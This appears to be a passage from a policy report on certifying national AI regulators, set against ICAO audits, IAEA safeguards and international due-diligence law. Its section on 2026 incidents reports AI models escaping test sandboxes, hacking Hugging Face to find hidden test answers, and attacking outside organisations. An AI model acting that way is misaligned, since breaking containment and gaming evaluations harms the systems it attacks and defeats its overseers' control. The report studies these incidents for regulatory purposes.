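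Some rules for the upper tiers require a government to have taken action. A country can reach S or A, the top two tiers, for control over deployment only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. Five of the 24 countries qualified. Sixteen reached the top two tiers for setting standards, but only six did for reporting incidents. Across the indicators on institutions, 51 per cent of results were S or A, compared with 36 per cent for verification and compliance and 27 per cent for accountability. The gap resembles the one between legislation and inspection in ICAO's scores.

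Requiring a record of action prevents a country from earning a high tier with legislation alone. But a country whose companies all behaved well would have no suspension to show, and a country with hardly any AI companies might have none either. The researchers also answered "no" whenever they could not find public evidence, so an effective but secretive regulator would get a poor result. They asked whether a dedicated budget exists but not whether it is large enough, so a regulator with two testers could get the same answer as one with two hundred.

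Anyone turning these tiers into certificates would also have to ask who assigned them. The writing group's members work mainly at Chinese institutions, and the contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. China is one of the countries assessed. One of the project's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also chairs the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The field is small enough that the same experts turn up repeatedly, and these ties don't show bias, but they would matter a great deal if a country could lose its markets because of a low tier.

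### The EU, the United States and China

The EU has the most complete set of powers, but it has had them only since 2 August 2026. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and for the first year, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains, the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines. An auditor who visited in July 2026 would have had to report that the EU had rules but could not enforce them.

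The European Commission's AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, companies with the most advanced models have extra duties to address large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", though the Act sets no number of days for these models.

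The Commission had begun to use these powers by early September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked some unnamed leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. As of 6 December it had gone no further than requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. An auditor who wanted to see penalties would find none, but this is weak evidence about the EU's willingness to impose them, because four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court.

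On the other criteria, the EU's record is mixed. The AI Office both promotes innovation and enforces the law, and an auditor would have to consider that dual role when judging its independence. The office has tried to make up for scarce expertise by hiring outsiders. Schwab and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has a contract to help it with methods for assessing loss of control. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check for itself how much computing a company used and whether its reported test results are accurate.

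The US government intervenes with much less basis in law. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, on criteria the administration had not specified. Without a standard to compare these decisions with, an auditor could not check whether officials had made them for safety reasons or had treated two companies alike. The auditor might still be impressed by the power itself, because few governments can stop a release.

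The auditor would also have to work out which body to audit. The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, although general agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive conduct in any industry. In July the White House was reviewing a plan for a body modelled on FINRA. Under a similar proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Three US states have passed laws that make developers publish safety plans, but ARI objects that these laws do not ensure the plans are any good. California's law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times the example threshold used by Trager and colleagues.

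China regulated earlier and in more detail. The World Internet Conference lists measures on generative AI services from 2023, on the labelling of AI-made content from 2025, and on human-like chatbots and AI agents from 2026. Under the 2023 measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs this system and has registered hundreds of services. The AI Office has no such check before release.

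The Chinese rules mainly cover services for the public and their output. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they may miss the internal models that worry ARI. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and would fail any test of independence from the government. A foreign auditor could confirm that the agency examines AI companies closely, but would find it much harder to learn how closely the agency examines them for dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control.

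If a certifier applied every criterion in full, none of the three would pass in December 2026. Failing all three at once would leave it with few important members to enforce its certificates. To avoid that, it could lower the standard until at least one of them passed, or give them all a few years to prepare.

### When models escaped from their tests

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped a secure test environment. The Next Web reported that they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were looking for the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Across ten of its own test runs, the UK's AISI recorded 19 occasions on which AI agents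 took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

It is not entirely clear how much the Commission knew, or when. In *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official is quoted as telling reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed it before the incidents became public. If that is right, the Commission had early notice but learned only what the companies chose to tell it, because it had no power to demand more until 2 August.

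Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounted that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In late November, according to Uuk, the Commission was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been, where the incidents had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. So about four months after the first disclosure, the only regulator in the twenty-jurisdiction survey that can act on its own evaluations apparently did not have a reliable count of incidents.

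The British institute had better information because it had run the tests itself, but it had no power to make a company act on the results. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, there was no federal AI regulator to tell. California's law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but as passed in 2025 it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. A break-in at a software company would probably not qualify as a loss of control under the law. Schwab and colleagues add that neither California's law nor the EU's requires companies to report near misses.

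#### Whether the AI Act covers the tests

The EU may have a more basic problem, because the AI Act may not apply at all when a model escapes from a test. This was the main question in October, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has nothing to enforce.

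One reply comes from people familiar with the Commission's thinking, who told Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the breach is the company's poor risk assessment, and the escape is evidence of it. A second reply is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the models did act in the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not fit well with a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment.

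The exemption applies before a model reaches the market, so it may cover OpenAI's unreleased model but not the company's other model, Sol, which appears to have been on sale already. The lawyers' argument is therefore strongest for unreleased models, which are also the ones regulators know least about. No court had decided the question by early December.

A certifier's judgment would depend on whether the lawyers are right. If they are, the AI Office did nothing wrong by failing to control the tests, but the EU's law leaves out an area where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred. The auditors would then give the EU a lower mark for its legal powers. If the lawyers are wrong, the law is adequate, and the auditors would ask how well the AI Office has used it since August.

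#### Whether ignorance should cost a state its certificate

Suppose that one of Corvane's models escapes from a test and enters a hospital's computers, and Estmark's AI Authority first learns of it from a newspaper. Before judging this a failure by the Authority, the auditors would need to find out why it didn't know sooner. Estmark's law may allow Corvane to say nothing, in which case parliament is to blame. If the law requires a report within three days and Corvane hid the incident, the Authority may have done all that anyone could expect, particularly if it goes on to investigate and fine the company. The Authority would be at fault if Corvane reported on time and nobody there opened the report.

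Only the unopened report is strong evidence that the regulator itself is inadequate. The gap in the law is a good reason to issue a finding against Estmark and set a deadline for closing it. The hidden incident would not justify decertification by itself, but it is a reason to look more closely, since a regulator that companies can easily deceive may be too weak. Penalising a state whenever an incident came to light would also give regulators a reason to conceal incidents.

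By this reasoning, the 2026 incidents would have justified early audits of the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not immediate decertification. If the AI Office had held full powers for a year or two and still could not say how many incidents had happened, the case for decertification would be much stronger.

### Forty states and an imperfect audit

Auditors will make mistakes even if everyone agrees on the standard. Suppose they audit 40 states, of which 32 have adequate regulators and eight do not. The audit correctly fails 80 per cent of the inadequate regulators and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the adequate ones. On average, the results would look like this.

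| | Adequate regulator | Inadequate regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the audit | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Passes the audit | 28.8 | 1.6 | 30.4 |
| All states | 32 | 8 | 40 |

A third of the states that fail the audit (3.2 out of 9.6) have adequate regulators. The audit correctly passes nine in ten adequate regulators, but there are four times as many adequate regulators as inadequate ones, so the one in ten it wrongly fails make up a large share of the failures.

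An appeal would help those states. Suppose every state that fails gets a second audit from a new team, with the same error rates, and loses its certificate only if it fails again. About 0.3 adequate regulators and 5.1 inadequate ones would then fail, so only about 6 per cent of the failures would be mistakes. But the number of inadequate regulators that hold a certificate would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Any version of the 2023 design that added an appeal would let some more inadequate regulators hold certificates.

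Importing states are supposed to learn something about companies from the certificate. Suppose an adequate regulator catches 70 per cent of its companies' breaches, an inadequate one catches 20 per cent, and every state has the same number of breaches. Across all 40 states, regulators catch (32 × 70 + 8 × 20) ÷ 40 = 60 per cent of breaches. In the states that pass the first audit, they catch (28.8 × 70 + 1.6 × 20) ÷ 30.4, or about 67 per cent. An importer that buys only from certified states is therefore somewhat safer, but regulators in those states still miss about a third of breaches.

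Even an audit that made no mistakes would raise detection in certified states only to 70 per cent, the rate that adequate regulators achieve. The certifier sees companies only through their regulators, because a firewall protects companies' secrets. If the audit stayed as it was and adequate regulators improved from 70 to 80 per cent, detection in certified states would rise to about 77 per cent. In this example, helping adequate regulators improve raises detection more than perfecting the audit does.

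The audits could also improve regulation even if importers learned nothing from them. If the threat of losing a certificate led four of the eight inadequate regulators to reform, the detection rate across all 40 states would rise from 60 to 65 per cent. Thailand's aviation authority did reform after a bad audit.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any AI regulator. The assumption that breaches are spread evenly is certainly wrong. If two countries were responsible for nine-tenths of the serious breaches, the system's value would depend mostly on the audits of those two countries' regulators.

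A good regulator's detection rate is also likely to stay well below 100 per cent for some time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of confidence that an examination of an AI company can provide. The examiner can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. So no regulator can now show an auditor that the companies it oversees are not deceiving it, and a certifier could not reasonably demand such proof.

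### How quickly a certificate goes out of date

The example describes the day after the audit, but regulators change, and a certifier finds out only when it checks again. If an adequate regulator deteriorates at a random moment in a four-year cycle, the next audit is on average two years away. That audit has a one-in-five chance of missing the problem, and each miss adds another four years. On average, the certifier would take about three years to notice. With annual audits, it would take about nine months. Both figures assume that an audit is no more likely to miss the problem if earlier audits missed it, which is optimistic if successive auditors use the same checklist.

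Meanwhile the certificate loses value. Suppose that 5 per cent of the adequate regulators in certified states become inadequate each year, and none of the inadequate ones improve. After four years without another audit, certified states would catch about 59 per cent of breaches, slightly less than the 60 per cent that all 40 states caught at the start, before certification screened out the weak ones.

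Changes in AI technology can also make a certificate misleading, even when the regulator has not changed. Uuk notes that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If new models reduced what an adequate regulator could catch from 70 per cent to 50, detection in certified states would fall to about 48 per cent, although the regulators would have the same laws, budgets and staff as when they passed.

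Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with an extra review after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would track whatever changes fastest. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold.

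A certifier could treat regulators similarly. It might need to read Estmark's statute only when parliament amends it, but it could check every few months how many testers the AI Authority employs and when it last received an unreleased model. The certificate could lapse if the number of testers fell below an agreed minimum. Under that rule, Estmark could not have kept its certificate until the next visit without replacing the testers Corvane hired away.

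Extra reviews after serious incidents would be harder to arrange. Incidents can cluster, as they did in the summer of 2026, when a certifier would have needed teams in Brussels, London and Washington within a few weeks. Even ICAO, with decades of practice, has recently completed only about one full or near-full audit a month.

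## How a finding against a regulator differs from an IAEA finding

The IAEA can find that a state has broken its promises about nuclear material, and the UN Security Council may then impose sanctions. A certifier that fails Estmark concludes only that other countries should not rely on Estmark's AI Authority to control companies such as Corvane. Calls for "an IAEA for AI" make the two findings easy to confuse, but a government deciding whether to admit foreign auditors will want to know which one it is risking.

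### What the IAEA measures

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all members except the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. Each state that makes these promises signs a safeguards agreement based on *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), a model text that the IAEA published in 1972. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the state's territory or under its control, including material that private companies hold.

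Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material early enough for other states to react. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state to run its own system for accounting for nuclear material and controlling it. The IAEA then verifies the results of that system, partly by taking its own measurements. For each area of a plant, inspectors compare what should be there with what is:

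material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 109.4 kg, the material unaccounted for is 0.6 kg. With measurements accurate to within 1 kg, this may just be error, and it is far below the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity. But the accounts of a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, with a measurement error of 1 per cent, could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if no one had stolen any. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras.

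So even a nuclear finding involves some judgement about error, but the inspectors know what they are looking for and how much of it would be dangerous. An auditor can count the unfilled tester posts at Estmark's AI Authority, but has no threshold comparable to 8 kg of plutonium for judging how many would be dangerous.

### What the Board may conclude

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether a state has failed to comply. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to correct it at once. It must also report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance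 and ask for the return of material and equipment. The IAEA can also suspend a persistent offender's membership rights.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this procedure automatic in theory, because the Statute says each body "shall" act. But the Statute sets no deadline. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take its last steps one after another or all at once.

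Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can find that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that the state has diverted no material to weapons. This is a weaker conclusion than a finding of diversion, because nobody has to show that any material is missing. The Board may then report the state to the Security Council, though it doesn't have to, and it may use the other measures in Article XII.C. Before acting, it must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

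Without this weaker conclusion, a state could avoid any finding by refusing inspectors access. ICAO's auditors treat missing evidence in a similar way, but a paragraph 19 finding is much harder to challenge than one of theirs. Most disputes over a safeguards agreement can go to arbitration, but INFCIRC/153 excludes disputes over these findings. The 2023 design for an IAIO has no appeal procedure, and copying the nuclear model would not supply one.

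### The finding against Iran

The IAEA rarely finds a state in non-compliance. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases in the history of safeguards. One was Iran, and the IAEA Board of Governors made a new finding against it on 12 June 2025.

The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), sets out the evidence. Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at places Iran had never declared. The Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that the sites had belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had also kept unknown material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and then moved it elsewhere. Its explanations were not technically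 credible, and it had cleaned up some of the sites.

The Board drew both conclusions open to it, finding that Iran's failures to cooperate over these sites since 2019 amounted to non-compliance and that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It did not find that Iran had diverted any material or was building a bomb. Nineteen of the 35 governors voted for the resolution, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*.

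The Board then postponed the report to the Security Council that the Statute requires. The resolution also expressed support for talks between Iran and the United States, and the governors may have wanted to keep the report as a threat.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. That November the Board called on Iran to apply safeguards in full and to account for its enriched uranium. In response, Iran cancelled an arrangement for restarting inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

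Iran's enriched uranium soon became a more urgent problem than the old undeclared sites. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the first attacks. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) therefore describes it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site but hasn't been able to check, although it normally aims to detect the diversion of such material within about a month.

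On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Twenty-three governors voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

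The Security Council met on 27 October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). After an earlier referral in 2006, the Council passed resolutions ordering Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposing sanctions when it refused. Six of these were already back in force by the time of the new referral, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) records. They had returned under the 2015 nuclear deal, which let sanctions come back unless the Council voted to stop them. Even so, the committee that oversees UN sanctions was paralysed when the Board voted, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

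Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. In the three months before the Board's November meeting, they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), and a Foreign Ministry spokesman denied that Iran had ever been in non-compliance (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*). The IAEA's Director General replies that there is no technical obstacle to inspections.

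The Board can use paragraph 19 without settling that argument, because the test is only whether the IAEA can verify, regardless of who is at fault if it can't. This makes sense for bomb material, because missing uranium is just as dangerous if the records were lost in an air raid. The same rule would be harsh for AI regulators, since a certifier that applied it strictly would have to fail an authority whose files had been destroyed in an accidental fire.

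### The two findings compared

| | Finding against an AI regulator | IAEA finding |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The state's AI laws and how its regulator applies them | The state's nuclear material, and its declarations about that material |
| Evidence | Statutes, licensing files, interviews, penalties | Accounts, measurements, seals, cameras, samples |
| Standard | Minimum requirements that the certifier can revise | The safeguards agreement that the state signed |
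| Degree | Graded ratings are possible, though a state either holds a certificate or doesn't | Non-compliance, or inability to verify |
| Whose conduct | Legislators and officials who oversee private companies | The state that owes the accounts and the access |
| Who decides | The 2023 design leaves this open | The Board of Governors, by simple majority |
| What follows | A repair plan, then lost trade if the repair fails | A demand to correct the problem, and a report to the Security Council |

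An AI certifier could borrow one of the IAEA's rules on evidence. When a state considers the design of a nuclear plant especially sensitive, INFCIRC/153 lets inspectors study the documents on the state's premises without taking copies away. Estmark's auditors could likewise read Corvane's file at the AI Authority's office without taking copies. They might still remember what they read, but the certifier's headquarters would hold no copy for a spy to steal. The Authority would also find it harder to use Corvane's secrets as an excuse for withholding evidence.

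The row on standards may matter most to a state deciding whether to join. The IAEA and the state must both agree to any change in a safeguards agreement, so the IAEA can't tighten the obligations by itself. The IAIO could, so by joining, Estmark would accept future requirements it hasn't seen.

The difference in degree is smaller than the table suggests, because the IAEA also draws graded conclusions outside its formal findings. According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), its staff could no longer conclude for 2019 that all nuclear material in one state remained in peaceful activities, although they had previously done so. The state lost a favourable assessment without being found to have broken its agreement, which is much closer to decertification than anything the Board did to Iran.

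The IAEA Board decides by simple majority, so Russia and China could not stop it from reporting Iran to the Security Council, but they can stop the Council from acting on the report. FATF decides by consensus, which makes it easier for a large member to block the finding itself. If the IAIO used a majority vote and left penalties to each importing state, no single government could veto either the finding or the penalties.

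Trager and colleagues note that it is debatable whether the IAEA enforces anything, since it only refers violations to the Security Council, which may not act. When the Council acts, its sanctions bind every UN member. Losing a certificate would close only the markets of participating states. The loss might have little effect on Estmark if no participating state bought anything from Corvane.

### Promising a result and promising an effort

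International lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. If Estmark promised that no company would train an unlicensed model on its territory, a single hidden training run would put it in breach. If it promised to make adequate efforts to prevent such runs, a hidden run alone would not establish a breach, and somebody would have to examine those efforts. A promise of adequate efforts to control private actors is a due diligence obligation.

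The NPT's ban on making nuclear weapons is an obligation of result, so a government that makes one can't excuse itself by pointing to its efforts to comply. The duty to cooperate with inspectors, which the IAEA's June 2025 finding said Iran had broken, is more like an obligation of conduct. But that finding concerned the Iranian government's own conduct, whereas an AI regulator has to control somebody else's.

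The closest legal parallel to an AI regulator comes from deep-sea mining. A company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the state must ensure that the company follows the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained this duty in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it is a duty of conduct, so a sponsor doesn't breach it every time the company breaks the rules. A sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage the company causes.

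The sponsor also has duties of its own, including applying the best environmental practices and giving people a way to claim compensation, according to the tribunal's press release, ITLOS (2011). A state can break these duties even if its mining company does nothing wrong. They resemble the requirements that an AI certifier would check as technical compliance, such as a law that lets the regulator halt a project. The state's duty to ensure that companies comply is closer to what the certifier would assess as effectiveness.

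The Chamber also held that due diligence requires more care for riskier activities, and that measures that were once careful enough can become inadequate as knowledge improves. An AI regulator that tested models competently in 2023 could therefore be negligent if it used the same tests in 2026.

It is less clear whether poor states owe as much as rich ones. Poisel emphasises in *Deep Seabed Mining* that the Chamber set the same high standard for rich and poor sponsors. Otherwise companies could have looked for the sponsor with the weakest rules, as some shipowners do when choosing a flag state.

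The International Court of Justice allowed more for differences between states in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* records that the Court unanimously affirmed a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. *ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that this duty requires due diligence, which depends partly on what is reasonable in a state's circumstances, though general standards suited to the size of the risk also apply. ASIL's commentary quotes the Court's reference to states' "respective capabilities" under the Paris Agreement.

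A certifier that applied one minimum standard to every state would be following the Chamber. A poor state could then do everything within its means, and so meet its due diligence obligation as the International Court of Justice describes it, but still fail the audit. A certified state with a good regulator might also breach its obligation by ignoring one clear warning about one model, without deserving to lose its certificate.

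Both opinions are advisory and concern the environment, so they are better evidence of how a court would reason about an AI regulator than of what states are already obliged to do. States also have an older and more general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm foreign states, but it is uncertain how far that duty covers damage from an AI model.

#### When a company's act becomes the state's

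States do not automatically answer for what private companies do. According to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the law firm Hausfeld's account of the climate opinion, a company's conduct is not attributable to the state, but the state can still be responsible for failing to regulate the company with due diligence. If Corvane harmed people abroad, Estmark would answer for any negligence by its AI Authority, not for Corvane's decision.

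The UN's International Law Commission set out exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A company's act counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or if the state later acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own. The conduct of a government body always counts as the state's, so any failure by a regulator is a failure by the state.

The International Court of Justice had already applied similar reasoning in 1980, to the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. It found that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy, but it did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's own act. The occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it, even though the militants' conduct had changed little.

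### Whether losing a certificate is a breach at all

The IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached an obligation, because it had not honoured its safeguards agreement. Estmark might never have promised anyone that it would keep its certificate. In that case, decertification means that Estmark no longer meets a standard, but it has broken no law. Similarly, Brazil was not in breach of anything before the EU judged its data-protection law adequate in 2026, and there is no FATF treaty for a country on FATF's grey list to violate.

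If states founded the IAIO by treaty and each member made a binding promise to maintain an effective regulator, the finding behind decertification could also be a finding that the state had broken that promise. A certifier could get the same result without a founding treaty by having each applicant sign a binding agreement with it. But in its simplest form the 2023 design seems to involve no such promise, and Estmark could leave by giving up its certificate.

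Under international law, a state that breaches an obligation must stop the breach and repair the damage. The states it has injured may also take countermeasures, temporarily suspending some of their own obligations towards it. If Estmark had broken no obligation, an importing state couldn't justify restricting Estmark's products as a countermeasure. It would have to show that its existing trade commitments allowed the restriction.

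Governments might find it easier to accept a judgement that didn't accuse them of breaking the law. Estmark's diplomats could describe the loss of the certificate as a technical setback, and the certifier could help by avoiding the word "non-compliance". Corvane would still lose the same customers, however the loss was described.

Another state could also use an audit report against Estmark in a later dispute. If Corvane's model caused serious harm abroad, the injured state could cite the auditors' conclusion that the AI Authority had tested nothing. This would help show that Estmark had not exercised due diligence, but it wouldn't settle the case. A tribunal would still have to establish that Estmark owed such a duty and that proper oversight would probably have prevented the harm.

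### An unlicensed training run

Suppose Estmark requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Corvane has a licensed data centre with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The data centre could reach the threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Corvane starts a run above the threshold without a licence for it.

To compare the two kinds of finding, suppose also that Estmark has signed an AI safeguards agreement modelled on INFCIRC/153. No such agreement exists, but this one would require Estmark to declare every run above the threshold and would let international inspectors check that it had.

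#### The company hides the run

At first only a few people at Corvane know about the run, which they disguise as ordinary work for customers. The data centre draws 70 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Nobody could overlook that much power use, but the centre draws roughly the same amount when serving customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies' own figures for the computing they use.

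An auditor from a certifier would ask what the AI Authority had done. If the Authority had inspected the data centre that spring, compared the customer records with the electricity bills and found nothing odd, the auditor might have no finding against it. If it had never visited, the auditor would have a finding even if Corvane had trained nothing. Legally, the training run would be Corvane's act, and Estmark would have met a due diligence obligation if its precautions were adequate.

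Estmark's declaration was wrong under the safeguards agreement, so the agency's board could find non-compliance without showing that any official knew about the run. In practice, it might choose not to. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that some of its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it, and the government denied having known. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. So the IAEA can take a state's ignorance into account, although its agreements don't require it to.

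The inspectors would also need something to measure, and could keep accounts of chip-hours as the IAEA does of plutonium. The hidden run uses about 69 million chip-hours, or 16 per cent of the 438 million the data centre provides in a year. Fairly rough accounts would reveal a gap of that size if the records had not been falsified. For a company with a million chips, the same run would be 0.8 per cent of the total and could easily fall within the measurement error, as missing plutonium can at a large processing plant. Chip-hours also leave no material to test afterwards. Inspectors found uranium particles in Iran years after the work had ended, but if a company deletes its logs, its electricity bill may be the only evidence left. Meters built into the chips would help, but Ansari classes them as still needing research and development.

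#### The regulator finds out and does nothing

On day 20, an Authority inspector discovers the run and reports it. The head of the Authority puts the report in a drawer because the minister is fond of Corvane, and the run continues for another 38 days.

The certifier now has strong grounds for a finding, and possibly for decertification. The Authority had the information and presumably the power to stop the run, so a shortage of staff is no excuse. The run is still legally Corvane's act, but the decision to ignore it is Estmark's. If Estmark owes other states due diligence, it has probably breached that duty.

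The safeguards finding also becomes more serious. Estmark's declaration was already wrong, but now an official knows this and leaves it uncorrected, which turns an ordinary mistake into something close to concealment. The agency's board would have much less reason to show the leniency that South Korea received.

#### The state orders the run

Now suppose the minister had told Corvane to start the run and hide it from the Authority. Corvane would have been acting on the state's instructions, so its conduct would be attributable to Estmark. This would be the most serious case under the safeguards agreement, because the government would have secretly done something it had promised to declare.

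What the certifier should do depends on why the minister gave the order. If the minister wanted to help Corvane overtake a foreign competitor, the model is civilian and the certifier should fail Estmark, because a regulator can hardly control companies that a minister can quietly exempt. But if the army wanted the model, it may count as military AI, which Trager and colleagues leave out of their design. The auditors might then have to ignore the run, even though they could have failed Estmark for overlooking the same run if Corvane had acted alone.

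The IAEA has a partial solution to this problem. INFCIRC/153 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The state must first tell the IAEA, agree an arrangement with it and promise not to use the material in weapons. It must also keep the IAEA informed of how much material is outside safeguards, but it doesn't have to reveal details of the military project. An AI certifier could require a state to declare in advance how many chips it was taking for military work. The auditors would learn nothing about the model, but the minister could no longer wait until they discovered Corvane's run to call it military.

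### Where the IAEA also judges regulators

The contrast is weaker than it first appears, because the IAEA assesses national authorities as well as nuclear material. Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires it to take "due account of the technical effectiveness" of the state's own accounting system. The document lists what that system should include, such as ways to measure material, estimate the errors and check that staff are following procedures. It also requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid repeating its work unnecessarily. The IAEA therefore has to decide how far it can rely on a national authority, which is also the central decision in jurisdictional certification. The difference is that IAEA inspectors can then measure the nuclear material themselves.

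The IAEA has also moved away from judging one facility at a time. According to an IAEA background document, states accepted safeguards on particular facilities or materials under its older agreements. Agreements based on INFCIRC/153 cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. More recently, the IAEA (2014) described an approach in which it considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole.

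The IAEA also reviews nuclear safety regulators on voluntary missions, but it doesn't report a bad review to its Board of Governors as non-compliance. Keeping these reviews separate from its findings about weapons probably makes governments more willing to invite the missions, since admitting a shortage of inspectors can't lead to a referral to the Security Council. An AI certifier couldn't offer the same protection, because its review of the regulator would decide whether the state kept its access to markets.

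The two kinds of finding are most alike when a regulator fails so badly that incompetence is hard to believe as the explanation. If the Authority skipped every inspection of Corvane but carried out all the others, or lost only Corvane's records, the auditors would begin to suspect that somebody in the government was protecting the company.

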